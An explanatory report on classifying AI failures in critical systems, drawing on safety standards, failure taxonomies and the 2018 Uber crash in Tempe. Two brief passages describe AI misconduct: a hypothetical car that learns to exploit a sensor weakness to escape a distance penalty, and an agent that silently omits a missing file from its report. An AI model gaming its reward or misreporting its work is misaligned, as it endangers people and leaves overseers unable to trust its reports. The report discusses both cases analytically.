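# Classifying AI failures in critical systems, and why classification comes before countermeasures

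## Critical systems, AI components and what counts as a failure

A critical system is one whose failure can kill or seriously injure people, cause major damage, or cut off an essential service. The usual examples are road vehicles, hospital equipment, aircraft, power grids and telephone networks. An AI component is a part of such a system whose behaviour was learned from data instead of written as rules by a programmer. In a car, it may be the pedestrian detector, which draws boxes around people in camera images. A hospital may use a model to check head scans and move suspected bleeds to the top of the radiologist's list. A grid operator may use one to forecast tomorrow's electricity demand, so that enough power stations are running to meet it.

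How much an AI component's mistake matters depends on how the rest of the system uses its output. *Understanding AI Risks in Transportation* (Yu, Hulse and Irshad, 2024), a US Department of Transportation white paper written with NASA, sorts AI components into three roles on this basis. A component in a supporting role does something unrelated to the trip, such as recommending music, and its failure disables a feature or at worst distracts the driver. A component in a functional role, such as traffic prediction for navigation, helps to complete the trip but does not directly affect safety, though a bad prediction can still leave a vehicle stranded somewhere dangerous. In a safety-critical role, such as obstacle detection or lane recognition, a failure can hurt people directly.

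This scheme classifies maintenance prediction as functional when the maintenance is non-essential and as safety-critical when safety depends on it. So the same model, with the same error rate, could matter little when it forecasts the wear of a seat heater and a great deal when it forecasts the wear of a brake. Designers can also choose a component's role. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a model that helps operators see where leaked gas is going. Its designers kept the model independent of the safety function, so faults in the checks around the model may trigger needless action but leave the protection intact. Engineers can use a component's role to decide how much evidence to demand, but Yu and colleagues caution that naming the role does not show that the component is safe.

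### From fault to failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines three linked terms. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers to its users departs from the correct service. An error is a wrong part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the actual or supposed cause of an error. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) applies essentially the same vocabulary to AI.

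A fault can lie dormant for years. Suppose a pedestrian detector was trained on images that included almost nobody under an umbrella at night. The fault is present when the car leaves the factory but has no effect on dry evenings. When someone with an umbrella comes into view at night, the fault becomes active and the detector's internal state is wrong.

Many errors never cause a failure. Avižienis and colleagues give two reasons: the system may have redundancy, planned or accidental, and the incorrect part of its state may never be used or may be replaced by a correct value in time. For example, if a detector loses a person in one video frame and finds her in the next, the driver will never notice the error.

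The chain also repeats from one level to the next. When the detector reports an empty road, it has failed as a detector. For the planning software that receives the report, that failure is an external fault, which can cause an error there and then a failure of the whole car. The statement "the system failed" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which system.

Deciding whether a system has failed can take judgement. Avižienis and colleagues measure failure against what the system is for, and the written specification may itself be the fault. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes robotaxis in San Francisco that got in the way of emergency crews. The city's responders reported at least 55 such incidents, and the fire department later reported 74. A robotaxi may stop because it cannot handle a situation safely, as its designers intended. Under ISO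 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, a hazard comes from malfunctioning behaviour, meaning a departure from design intent, so a car that halts as designed has not malfunctioned. It has still failed if the job of a car on a public road includes letting fire engines through. The incidents delayed emergency crews, though nobody definitively showed that any of the incidents harmed a person.

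Sources define and order the terms in this chain differently. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, follows a software-engineering vocabulary in which the error comes first and the fault is its manifestation. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines a failure as an event that results in a fault, the reverse of the 2004 order. Anyone who merges incident records kept under these different conventions will mix causes with results unless they translate the terms first.

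### Random and systematic failures

Safety engineers divide failures by origin. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Failures and Failure Classification* takes its definitions from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. A random hardware failure occurs at an unpredictable time and results from physical degradation, as when a relay wears out. A systematic failure, such as a programming mistake, follows deterministically from a particular cause, and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or something similar can remove it.

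Random and systematic failures call for different defences. Nobody can predict when one relay will fail, but the failure rate may be predictable, as IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure* notes, and engineers can use it to calculate how many spares they need. Duplicating a relay helps because two relays seldom wear out at the same moment, but a duplicated program contains the same mistakes and will fail on the same input. According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), functional safety concentrated on random hardware failures until software took over more safety functions, and the emphasis then moved to systematic failures.

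The faults of learned components look systematic at first. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) locates them in the training set, the learning algorithm or the structure of the network, none of which wears out. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021) also treats biased datasets and fragile models as systematic faults, like ordinary software bugs. A learned component returns the same output when given the same input in the same state.

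But developers describe these components by error rates, which safety standards do not do for software. Yu and colleagues report that engineers in aviation often consider software failure rates "impossible to quantify". *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) argues that a probability target still makes sense for a learned component, because some design faults will certainly remain and testers can estimate how often operation will activate them.

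The worked example is a stop-sign recogniser. When a stop sign is present, the chance that the recogniser misses it without a warning must stay below 0.002, and the developers want 99.99% statistical confidence that it does. On 100,000 test images with stop signs, a true rate of 0.002 would produce 200 such misses on average, so 190 could easily be luck. To support the claim at the required confidence, the recogniser must have fewer than 149.

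That result holds only for the conditions of the test, which in the example are public streets in Germany. A car may cross into France, or the authorities may redesign the sign. Since nobody can test everything outside the intended scope, Kläs and colleagues assume the worst, namely that the recogniser always fails there. If *t* is the upper bound on the miss rate from testing and *s* is the chance that an input falls outside the scope, then

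risk ≤ *t* × (1 − *s*) + *s*

If one input in 2,000 is out of scope (*s* = 0.0005), those inputs use up a quarter of the total allowance of 0.002. The bound from testing then has to fall from 0.002 to about 0.0015.

Lundteigen and Rausand explain how a deterministic component can have a failure probability. If the triggering condition occurs at random, one can argue that the systematic failure does too. Most of the randomness comes from the traffic and the weather. Training adds some too, according to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), because it is a statistical process whose results carry random error. The failure rate therefore describes a detector together with its surroundings, and it can change when the car moves to another city even though the detector stays the same. Yu and colleagues see a practical difficulty here, since many of the expected hazards come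 from inputs that the developers did not consider in training.

Khlaaf objects to using hardware methods in this field, arguing that counting failures as if they were random does little to uncover the design problems that cause them. Her objection does not refute the stop-sign calculation, which concerns how often the recogniser fails rather than why, but it does show the limit of such a number. A hundred misses spread over all kinds of signs give the same failure rate as a hundred misses of signs half covered in snow, yet the two problems need different repairs.

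Standards are only beginning to cover AI components. ISO/IEC reported in 2024 that mature functional-safety standards did not address AI and that some explicitly forbade it. A technical specification on the subject is in draft, and voting on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* closed on April 11, 2026. The car industry has a separate document, ISO/PAS 8800, which covers the AI system and its models, while ISO 26262 covers the vehicle function as a whole and its conventional parts (*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, 2025). ISO (2026) has published risk-management guidance for medical devices that use machine learning, but it excludes large language models and generative AI.

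### Mode, cause, effect and harm

In an invented accident based on the earlier umbrella example, a woman crosses the road under a large umbrella on a wet night. An approaching car's detector reports an empty road, and the car does not brake. It hits her and breaks her leg.

The failure mode is the missed detection, in which the detector reported no person although one was present. Electropedia defines a failure mode as the "manner in which failure occurs", so the term covers what an observer could see, not why it happened. Electropedia's entry for *failure cause* (2024) defines the cause as the set of circumstances that led to the failure, which here were the thin training data, the darkness and the umbrella. The effect is what followed in the system, where the planning software held its speed and the car drove on into the crossing. Electropedia's entry for *failure effect* (2015) includes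 effects both inside and beyond the item that failed, so one has to name the item. The harm is the broken leg.

The failure mode, its cause, its effect on the car and the outcome can each change while the others stay the same. If the woman had jumped back, the mode, cause and effect on the car would have been identical, but the event would have been a near miss. A cracked lens could have caused the same missed detection, in which case retraining the model would have been a waste of money. If a second sensor had detected her, the detector would still have failed for the same reason, but the car would have stopped. A record containing only "pedestrian injured by automated car" fits more than one of these cases, so an engineer can't use it to work out what to fix.

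Even the definition of harm varies between standards. In ISO 26262 it means injury to people, as Koopman and Widen explain, while the ISO/IEC definition also includes damage to property and the environment. A car that destroys an empty bus shelter has therefore caused harm only under the ISO/IEC definition.

Lundteigen and Rausand warn that many data sources list causes as failure modes. They explain that engineers want to keep the categories separate because sorting by cause helps prevent a failure from recurring, and sorting by effect distinguishes critical failures from tolerable ones. Engineers also sort failures by detectability, because some are evident when they occur and others stay hidden until somebody runs a test or needs the function.

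Failure modes can be divided coarsely or finely, and "incorrect output" is too coarse a mode for a car. It covers both missing a real pedestrian and braking for an imaginary one, and making a detector more sensitive to reduce misses will tend to produce more false detections. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* argues that machine learning brings new faults but no new failure mode, since every fault ends in an incorrect output for some input. That is correct only at this coarse level. Lundteigen and Rausand divide the modes more finely even for a simple pump, which may give no output, too little, too much, or an output that fluctuates.

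### What makes a taxonomy usable

A taxonomy is a set of defined classes with rules for assigning cases to them. Two people who read the same report should arrive at the same label. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts the faults of cameras, lidar (laser ranging) and radar by origin into hardware, environmental, calibration, software and "synergistic" faults, the last for combinations. It records each fault's mechanism, visible symptom and affected subsystem separately, which avoids much of the confusion between cause and mode. Some boundaries still need clearer rules. The environmental class includes outside stress on the sensor hardware, and the hardware class includes physical degradation, so a sensor damaged by a hot summer could plausibly go into either.

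A classification scheme also needs good coverage, which is hard to combine with simplicity. Avižienis and colleagues said they wanted a taxonomy that was as complete and as simple as possible. They classify faults from eight viewpoints, including whether a fault arose in development or in use and whether somebody introduced it maliciously. Eight two-way choices would give 256 combined classes, of which they judged 31 likely, though they expected that others might turn up. A scheme with broad coverage can still miss what matters in a particular sector. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) makes this case for telecoms and energy, and proposes classes for events such as network disruptions.

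A usable taxonomy has to accept new classes without being rebuilt, because nobody can foresee them all. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) gives an idea of how many may be missing. It draws on 9,705 media articles about AI incidents, 6,893 of which described some action taken in response. Sorting those actions produced 23,994 label assignments, and 9,629 of them (about 40%) reflected patterns that the existing taxonomy of mitigations did not contain. The figures cover responses reported in the press and don't measure whether those responses worked.

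The remaining requirement is that a class should point to an action someone can take. Possenti and colleagues meet it by linking their classes to different safety analyses. They assign hardware, calibration and software faults to ISO 26262, and environmental interference to ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken. Khlaaf argues that attempts to list every possible harm of machine-learning models fail this requirement because they do not show how a harm applies to a particular system or how likely it is there.

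### The claim in two versions

A systemic countermeasure changes designs, rules or practice across a sector to prevent a whole class of failures. For example, every maker of automated cars could be required to test detection of partly hidden people at night. A repair after one accident can be much narrower, such as adding images of umbrellas to one manufacturer's training data. On one view of AI in critical systems, systemic countermeasures depend on classifying failures, and the classes must come from experience of real failures.

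The strong version of the claim is that no effective countermeasure is possible without a taxonomy drawn from experience. A single countermeasure that demonstrably works, but whose designers had no such taxonomy, would refute it.

The weak version is that without such a taxonomy, nobody can choose, rank or check countermeasures for a whole sector. On this view, an engineer may still find a good safeguard by analysis or by luck, but a regulator could not tell whether it deserves priority over another, or whether the failures it targets have become rarer since its adoption. A sector that chose, ranked and checked its countermeasures by some other means would refute this version.

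Both versions require experience, which is limited with new technology. Yu and colleagues note that engineers usually identify hazards by brainstorming and by studying the operating records of similar earlier systems, and that such records may not yet exist for AI-enabled systems.

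## How AI components fail

A failure mode is what an observer sees at the output, so engineers can list an AI component's failure modes before they know the causes. That makes failure modes a sensible starting point for a technology with a short operating record.

### What an observer can see

In a missed detection, the component reports nothing although something is there. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, give the example of a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background. The detector misses the person, so the car doesn't brake. Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, considers AI in the control of ships, reactors and vehicles, and divides this mode into two failures: the system may not recognise the hazard, or it may recognise the hazard but not send the alert. On a ship's bridge,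 the crew receives no alert in either case, but a better detector would fix only the failure to recognise.

In a false alarm, the component reports something that is not there. A familiar example is phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no visible reason and the vehicle behind may run into it. According to IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, a 2023 article by a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, the agency told Tesla in May 2022 that it had received 758 complaints of phantom braking in Model 3 and Model Y cars. The rate cannot be calculated from these complaints because nobody knows how many drivers did not report the problem. The cause was still unknown when the article appeared.

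A component can also detect an object but put it in the wrong class. In Valiaveedu's example, a ship's system classifies an iceberg as floating debris, and the ship speeds up instead of steering away. The wrong label may do more damage here than no detection, because it triggers a harmful response.

A perception system sometimes classifies an object correctly but gets its position wrong. In March 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise drove into the back of an articulated bus. IEEE Spectrum reports that Cruise blamed a model that had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of an ordinary bus.

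For components that estimate a quantity or forecast a future state, Valiaveedu names two failure modes, over-prediction and under-prediction, which show up as bias in the output. One is usually more harmful than the other. If a grid operator's model under-predicts tomorrow's demand, too few power stations will be running, whereas over-prediction mostly wastes fuel. An average error near zero can hide both modes, because the errors cancel if a forecast is far too high on Mondays and far too low on Tuesdays.

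Some failures appear only in a sequence of outputs. Uber's automated test car changed its classification of a pedestrian several times in the seconds before it killed her in Arizona in 2018. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) warns that controllers trained by reinforcement learning, which uses trial, error and reward, can also be unstable. Such controllers can be highly effective on complicated machinery and still behave unstably enough to cause a crash.

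A correct output can also arrive too late. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, traces delays to missed software deadlines, out-of-date commands and chips that slow down when they overheat. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car covers about seven metres in half a second, so a correct detection that comes half a second late may be useless. A test that checks only accuracy would still count it as a success. The survey therefore recommends tracking the age of commands and the share of deadlines missed.

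The remaining failure mode is high confidence in a wrong answer. Many components give each output a confidence score, meant to express how likely it is to be correct. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, explains that about 80% of detections with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. If only half are, planning software that relies on the score will give the detector's output far too much weight.

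Similarly, in the Cruise crash, the car's lidar detected the bus correctly, but the model discarded the lidar data and kept its own wrong estimate of the bus's position. There were two failures in this one crash: the estimate was wrong, and the model gave it too much weight. An incident form with a single box for the failure mode would record only one of them.

### Where the failures come from

In conventional safety engineering, developers check each part against a specification. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki point out that a learned component has a training set instead of a specification, and that a set of examples is necessarily incomplete. Even a diligent developer could not write all the missing rules, because people themselves recognise pedestrians partly by example. Developers can still write partial rules. For example, a rule that no pedestrian is over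 nine feet tall would remove some false detections.

Burton shows that an ordinary requirement such as "detect a pedestrian in the road" does not specify how far away the person may be, how much of the body may be hidden, or how many video frames in a row the detector may get wrong before the car does something dangerous. In reinforcement learning, the reward can be wrong in the same way. Salay and colleagues imagine a car that is penalized for driving too close to others. It could learn to avoid the penalty by exploiting a weakness in its sensors so that they no longer register the distance.

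Gaps and bias in the training data are a separate cause of failure and can remain even when everyone agrees on the requirement. The National Academies list situations that the data do not cover, boxes that annotators misplace or forget to draw, and the tendency of learning methods to do best on common cases. If one image in a thousand shows a wheelchair user, a detector can miss every one and still be right on 99.9% of the images. The National Academies therefore want developers to verify accuracy in every part of the operating domain, the full range of conditions in which the system is supposed to work.

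Even good data can stop matching the world. The National Academies describe three origins of this mismatch, which engineers call distribution shift:

- The system enters conditions that its training data covered poorly, such as stop signs in a snowstorm.
- The developers trained it on simulations that differ from reality.
- Cases that were rare in training become common in use.

A medical imaging system may make more errors when it moves from a university hospital to one that treats mainly veterans, because the mix of cases changes. Suppose it errs on 1% of common cases and 20% of rare ones. If rare cases make up 2% of the total at the university hospital, its overall error rate there is about 1.4%. If the same kinds of cases make up 30% at the veterans' hospital, the error rate rises to 6.7%, even though the model is unchanged.

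Smith and colleagues sort shifts by whether the inputs, the outputs, or the relationship between them has changed. The repair depends on which of these changed. When a robotaxi fleet moves to a city with longer buses, developers can add new training images to the old ones, which remain correct. But if a city changes the meaning of a road marking, someone has to replace the old labels because they are now wrong.

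A component can also give right answers for an irrelevant reason. The National Academies cite a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Ordinary testing easily misses this, because test images from the same source will also show bears in snow. One way to detect it is to change the background and see whether the answer changes.

People can deliberately cause failures by slightly altering an image, or putting stickers on a real object, so that a vision system misreads it. The National Academies reported in 2025 that on RobustBench, a public benchmark for resistance to such attacks, accuracy under attack had not risen much above 70%. Mathematical methods can guarantee resistance to a few narrow kinds of manipulation, but they do not scale to large networks. The stop-sign calculation of Kläs and colleagues assumes that the test images resemble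 what the car will meet. Manipulation undermines this assumption because attackers look for exceptions to it.

Finally, the model may work as well as ever while something around it fails. *Physical AI* lists cameras blinded by bright light, lost data packets, sensors whose clocks disagree and batteries whose voltage drops. IEEE Spectrum describes how 20 Cruise cars lost their connection to the company's remote-operations centre and caused a huge traffic jam. Retraining a model would not have restored the connection. Salay and colleagues point out that published lists of neural-network faults can include conventional faults in the software that runs the network, such as a neuron randomly changing its connections.

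### Functional insufficiencies and Burton's causal model

Most of these causes involve no breakdown, so they fit badly under ISO 26262, which focuses on malfunctions. ISO 21448 does cover them. It defines a functional insufficiency as a limit in what a system was specified or able to do, and a triggering condition as the circumstance in operation that turns that limit into hazardous behaviour. In the umbrella accident, the insufficiency is the detector's inability to recognise people under umbrellas, and the triggering condition is the wet night with an umbrella on the crossing. Harm requires both, so engineers can either improve the detector or keep the car off the road on wet nights.

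Burton fits the two terms into the older chain from fault to failure:

cause → insufficiency → triggering input → wrong model output → inadequate correction → unsafe action

Too little training data, for example, might leave a model unable to do part of its task, and this inability is called an insufficiency. When an input exposes the insufficiency, the model's output is wrong. Burton does not count this alone as a failure of the machine-learning system, because the system also includes software that checks or corrects the model's output. The system fails only if that software lets the error through and an unsafe action can follow. Burton's account excludes broken chips and programming mistakes because existing functional-safety standards cover them.

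Burton proposed that ISO/PAS 8800, the car industry's document on AI, should refer to a causal model of this kind. A committee was still drafting the document at the time.

The model comes with a condition for acceptable safety. Let *A* mean that an input lies within the assumed operating conditions, and *G* that the system's output meets its safety guarantee. The system is acceptable if

P(*G* | *A*) ≥ *AC*

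where *AC* is the lowest probability of success that the developers will tolerate. Testers estimate the left side by counting how often the guarantee holds in tests. The estimate is only approximate, Burton warns, because nobody can fully describe how often each situation occurs on the open road.

The distribution of errors also matters. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of video frames, and the car becomes unsafe only after ten misses in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability of ten in a row is 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. But if the detector finds 99 out of 100 pedestrians in every frame and never detects the hundredth, who wears dark clothes, the miss rate per frame is still 1% and the car becomes unsafe in one of every hundred encounters. Burton notes that later processing can filter out scattered errors, while consecutive ones are harder to catch.

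Missed detections are also harder to catch than false ones. A checking program can reject a reported pedestrian who moves impossibly fast, but when the detector misses a pedestrian, the program has no report to examine. It would need a second source, such as radar, to catch the error.

Burton applies this reasoning to a pedestrian detector and matches classes of error with causes and measures. For use during operation, Burton suggests a plausibility check for false detections caused by accidental correlations, and a test of whether the input resembles the training data for those caused by distribution shift. For overconfident classifications, Burton suggests recalibration before release and lists no measure during operation. The classification came from analysis rather than from a collection of accidents. This is only weak evidence against the strong version of the claim about countermeasures,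 because Burton offers the measures as suggestions and reports no results for them.

### When an accurate output is dangerous

In Burton's chain, a wrong output leads to the hazard, but Smith and colleagues argue that an accurate output can be hazardous too. They compare each output with several limits. One sets how close to the truth an output must be to count as accurate, another sets what the requirements allow, and a safety threshold marks where the wider system enters a hazardous state. These limits can differ. For example, if a lane-position estimate counts as accurate within 10 centimetres, an estimate that is off by 8 centimetres is accurate, but on a narrow bridge it might already put the car too close to oncoming traffic.

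From this they derive four "hazard contribution modes", the ways a learned component's output can contribute to a hazardous state. An output is expected if it matches what validation led the developers to anticipate.

| Mode | Example from Smith and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Expected and accurate | A lane-keeping system measures the distance to a lane marking correctly, but road workers have removed that marking and the lane now runs elsewhere |
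| Expected with error | Sensor errors make the lane boundary seem farther away than it is, and the car drifts out of its lane |
| Unexpected and accurate | A drone on a head-on course banks left, which its training rewarded, while the other aircraft banks right as the rules of the air require |
| Unexpected with error | A detector that did well in validation misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background |

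Unlike failure modes, hazard contribution modes exclude component failures that create no hazard. They also include hazardous actions that a list of component failures might leave out, such as the drone's left turn, which is the best action by the standard of its training. Smith and colleagues therefore want engineers to use their modes alongside conventional failure analysis.

Different classes of failure also need different defences. Developers can largely prevent the expected modes by including known hazards in the training data and tests. For unexpected outputs, they must rely more on monitors that catch dangerous outputs during operation and on some means of recovery.

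Investigators may struggle to sort incidents with this scheme, though. Whether an output was expected depends on what the developers knew and tested, and investigators may have no record of that. Engineers may also disagree about whether an output was accurate. One may say that the lane-keeping system measured the distance correctly, and another that it misclassified an obsolete lane marking as a current one. Smith and colleagues offer the modes as a guide for thinking about hazards and do not present them as complete.

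*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) describes the opposite case, a large error that does no harm. It studies TaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's position from camera images as the aircraft taxis on a runway. The paper compares the starting positions that lead to failure of the whole system with those where the network's error exceeded a threshold. The aircraft taxied safely from some positions with large errors, while in certain other regions a warning system trained on error size underestimated the danger. Many of the real failures lay near the runway's boundary lines, where the network may fail to estimate the aircraft's position correctly. An engineer who ranked TaxiNet's failures by error size would therefore repair some that are harmless while missing some dangerous ones.

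### Language models and agents

A language model can state an invented fact as fluently as a true one, which developers call hallucination. In many settings it would be safer for the model to admit that it does not know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that Artificial Analysis (2025) launched in November 2025. It began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) defines the score as

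hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the proportion of wrong answers among the questions a model either answers wrongly or declines. It leaves out correct answers, so a high rate indicates overconfidence rather than ignorance. A model that answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly at the other five has a rate of 100%. A model that answers 40 correctly, guesses wrongly at 15 and declines the other 45 has a rate of 25%, although it gives three times as many wrong answers. A hospital would need to know both the hallucination rate and the share of all answers that are wrong.

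Leading models differ widely on this measure. At the end of October 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The September and October figures are not strictly comparable because, in between, the firm removed questions that had become too easy.

Agents, which are models that carry out tasks through a series of actions, can also fail by omission. For example, an agent may be unable to find a file it needs, continue without it, and not mention this in its report. In Valiaveedu's terms, this resembles a failure to signal. Someone who checks every sentence of the report may find nothing false and still not learn that part of the work is missing.

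Artificial Analysis tested models outside critical systems, with questions on general subjects such as law, business and health. The results show that current models often guess when they do not know the answer. A hospital or a grid operator can't use these results to predict how often that will happen in its own systems, because the questions there are different and staff or other software may catch some of the errors.

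### Does machine learning add new failure modes?

Salay and colleagues argued in 2017 that the existing advice in ISO 26262 on analysing failures still applied to machine learning components. In their view, every fault ends in an incorrect output for some input, so a fault peculiar to machine learning can only raise the component's error rate.

Classified by its output, phantom braking is a false alarm, a kind of failure that smoke detectors have produced for decades. IEEE Spectrum calls it a failure mode that nobody had anticipated, but what surprised the experts was that it happened in these cars, and under conditions they could not explain.

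Silent and confident errors do not refute Salay and colleagues either. A conventional program with a mistake in one formula also returns a wrong number without warning, and an excessively high confidence value is itself an incorrect output. The difference is in how engineers find the mistake. They can check the formula against its specification, but a pedestrian detector has no complete specification.

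Clustered errors are just as familiar, since a program that mishandles leap years will fail every 29 February. But they expose a weak step in the argument, the assumption that a fault only raises the error rate. Two detectors with the same error rate can differ in how dangerous they are, as the example of the ten video frames shows. An analyst also has to know which inputs fail together, and the description "incorrect output for some input" doesn't include that.

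The accurate but hazardous outputs that Smith and colleagues describe come closer to a counterexample, because they are correct by the component's own standard. A defender of the claim could say the drone's left turn was incorrect given what the situation required, but that would make "incorrect" mean "hazardous" and the claim true by definition.

Salay and colleagues describe a different problem with retraining. Training twice on the same data can produce two different networks, which makes it difficult to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment. Updates to conventional software also break things that used to work, but a programmer can list the changed lines and focus the tests there, whereas retraining can change the entire network. A detector retrained to recognise people under umbrellas may become worse at recognising cyclists at dusk, even if its average accuracy improves.

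Each missed cyclist would still be an ordinary missed detection, so Salay and colleagues are largely right about the failure modes. Engineers can take most of those from older lists, and the new entries a taxonomy needs are mainly causes and triggering conditions. Developers also need such a taxonomy after retraining, because they have to test each new version again for every kind of failure they already know about.

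## How a wrong output becomes an accident

A detector's error leads to an accident only if the rest of the system fails to stop it. In an automated car, the rest of the system includes the planning software, the brakes, the person in the driver's seat, and the company and regulator that allowed the car onto the road. Investigators examined all of these after an automated Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018.

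### The last six seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's automated driving system, was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour (72 kilometres per hour) at night, on a dry road with street lighting. One Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. Herzberg, the pedestrian, was crossing where there was no crosswalk.

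The system detected objects by radar, lidar and camera, put each object in a class and predicted where it would go. For Herzberg, it recorded the following:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still, not in the car's way |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, not in the car's way |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
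| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, not in the car's way |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way |

The car detected Herzberg early enough, when it was still about 107 metres away, but its software predicted her path wrongly. The software predicted an object's path from the usual goal of objects in its class and from the object's earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the class changed. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it therefore treated her as a new object with no history. It assumed that an unknown object was standing still and that a bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane. On either assumption, she would not cross in front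 of the car.

Even if Uber's software had labeled her a pedestrian, it might not have predicted her path, because it did not account for pedestrians intending to cross away from a crosswalk. To predict her path, it would have had to classify her as a pedestrian continuously and extrapolate from her movement.

At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency. Uber had programmed the car to delay emergency braking for one second in such cases, to avoid braking violently for false alarms. During this "action suppression", the software checked the hazard and Uber relied on the operator to take over, although the car did not alert her. The car travelled almost 19 metres in that second.

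Under another rule, the software could brake hard only if this would still prevent the collision, and by then it would not. So 0.2 seconds before impact, the car sounded an alert and started a plan to slow down gradually. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

Removing the one-second delay alone would probably not have saved Herzberg. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer avoid the collision within Uber's braking limits, so the rule against braking merely to soften an impact would have applied a second earlier. Uber also limited how fast braking could build up to 5 m/s³, so the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum of 7 m/s², longer than the car had left. Uber later dropped the delay, allowed braking to soften an impact and raised the build-up limit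 to 20 m/s³, which cut the time needed to reach 7 m/s² to 0.35 seconds.

The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its own system turned on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, also repeated the situation on a closed course with a crash dummy, and the Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

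The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. Macrae (2022) notes in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* that police calculated Herzberg needed to walk only another 2.1 feet (64 centimetres) to be clear of the car. If Herzberg had walked slightly faster, the same errors would have produced a near miss.

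### Five labels for one crash

An analyst could classify this crash in at least five ways, and each label suggests a different countermeasure. Uber adopted changes under the first four after the crash. The NTSB recommended that the state of Arizona make the change in the last row.

| Label | What went wrong | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Component failure mode | The system kept changing Herzberg's class and never chose "pedestrian" | Improve the classification of pedestrians |
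| Software design | The software discarded her earlier positions, delayed braking and would not brake just to soften an impact | Keep the positions, drop the delay and brake even when a collision is unavoidable |
| Human supervision | The only operator was looking at her phone | Put two people in the car and sound a chime when the driver looks away |
| Company practice | Uber's test division had no safety department and rarely reviewed videos of its operators | Create a safety department and a formal system for managing risk |
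| Regulation | Arizona let companies test without first assessing their safety plans | Have experts assess a safety plan before the state issues a permit |

The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs. A database that allows only one cause might record "inattentive operator". The obvious response would be to discipline operators, which Uber had already tried. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine.

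Uber had also made inattention harder to notice. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and the other to record unusual events. Uber then gave both tasks to one person with a tablet, partly to run more cars. A second person might have seen Herzberg or told the operator to put the phone away. The cars also had cameras pointing at the operator, but investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had looked at this operator's videos before the crash.

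The evidence for the countermeasures is uneven. Uber reran the crash in simulation with software from September 2018, which classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. That software contained several changes, so the result doesn't show which mattered most. The effect of stricter regulation can't be tested by rerunning the crash. But a permit requirement would cover every company that tests cars in Arizona, whatever the defects in its software, while keeping an object's earlier positions helps only cars whose software would otherwise discard them.

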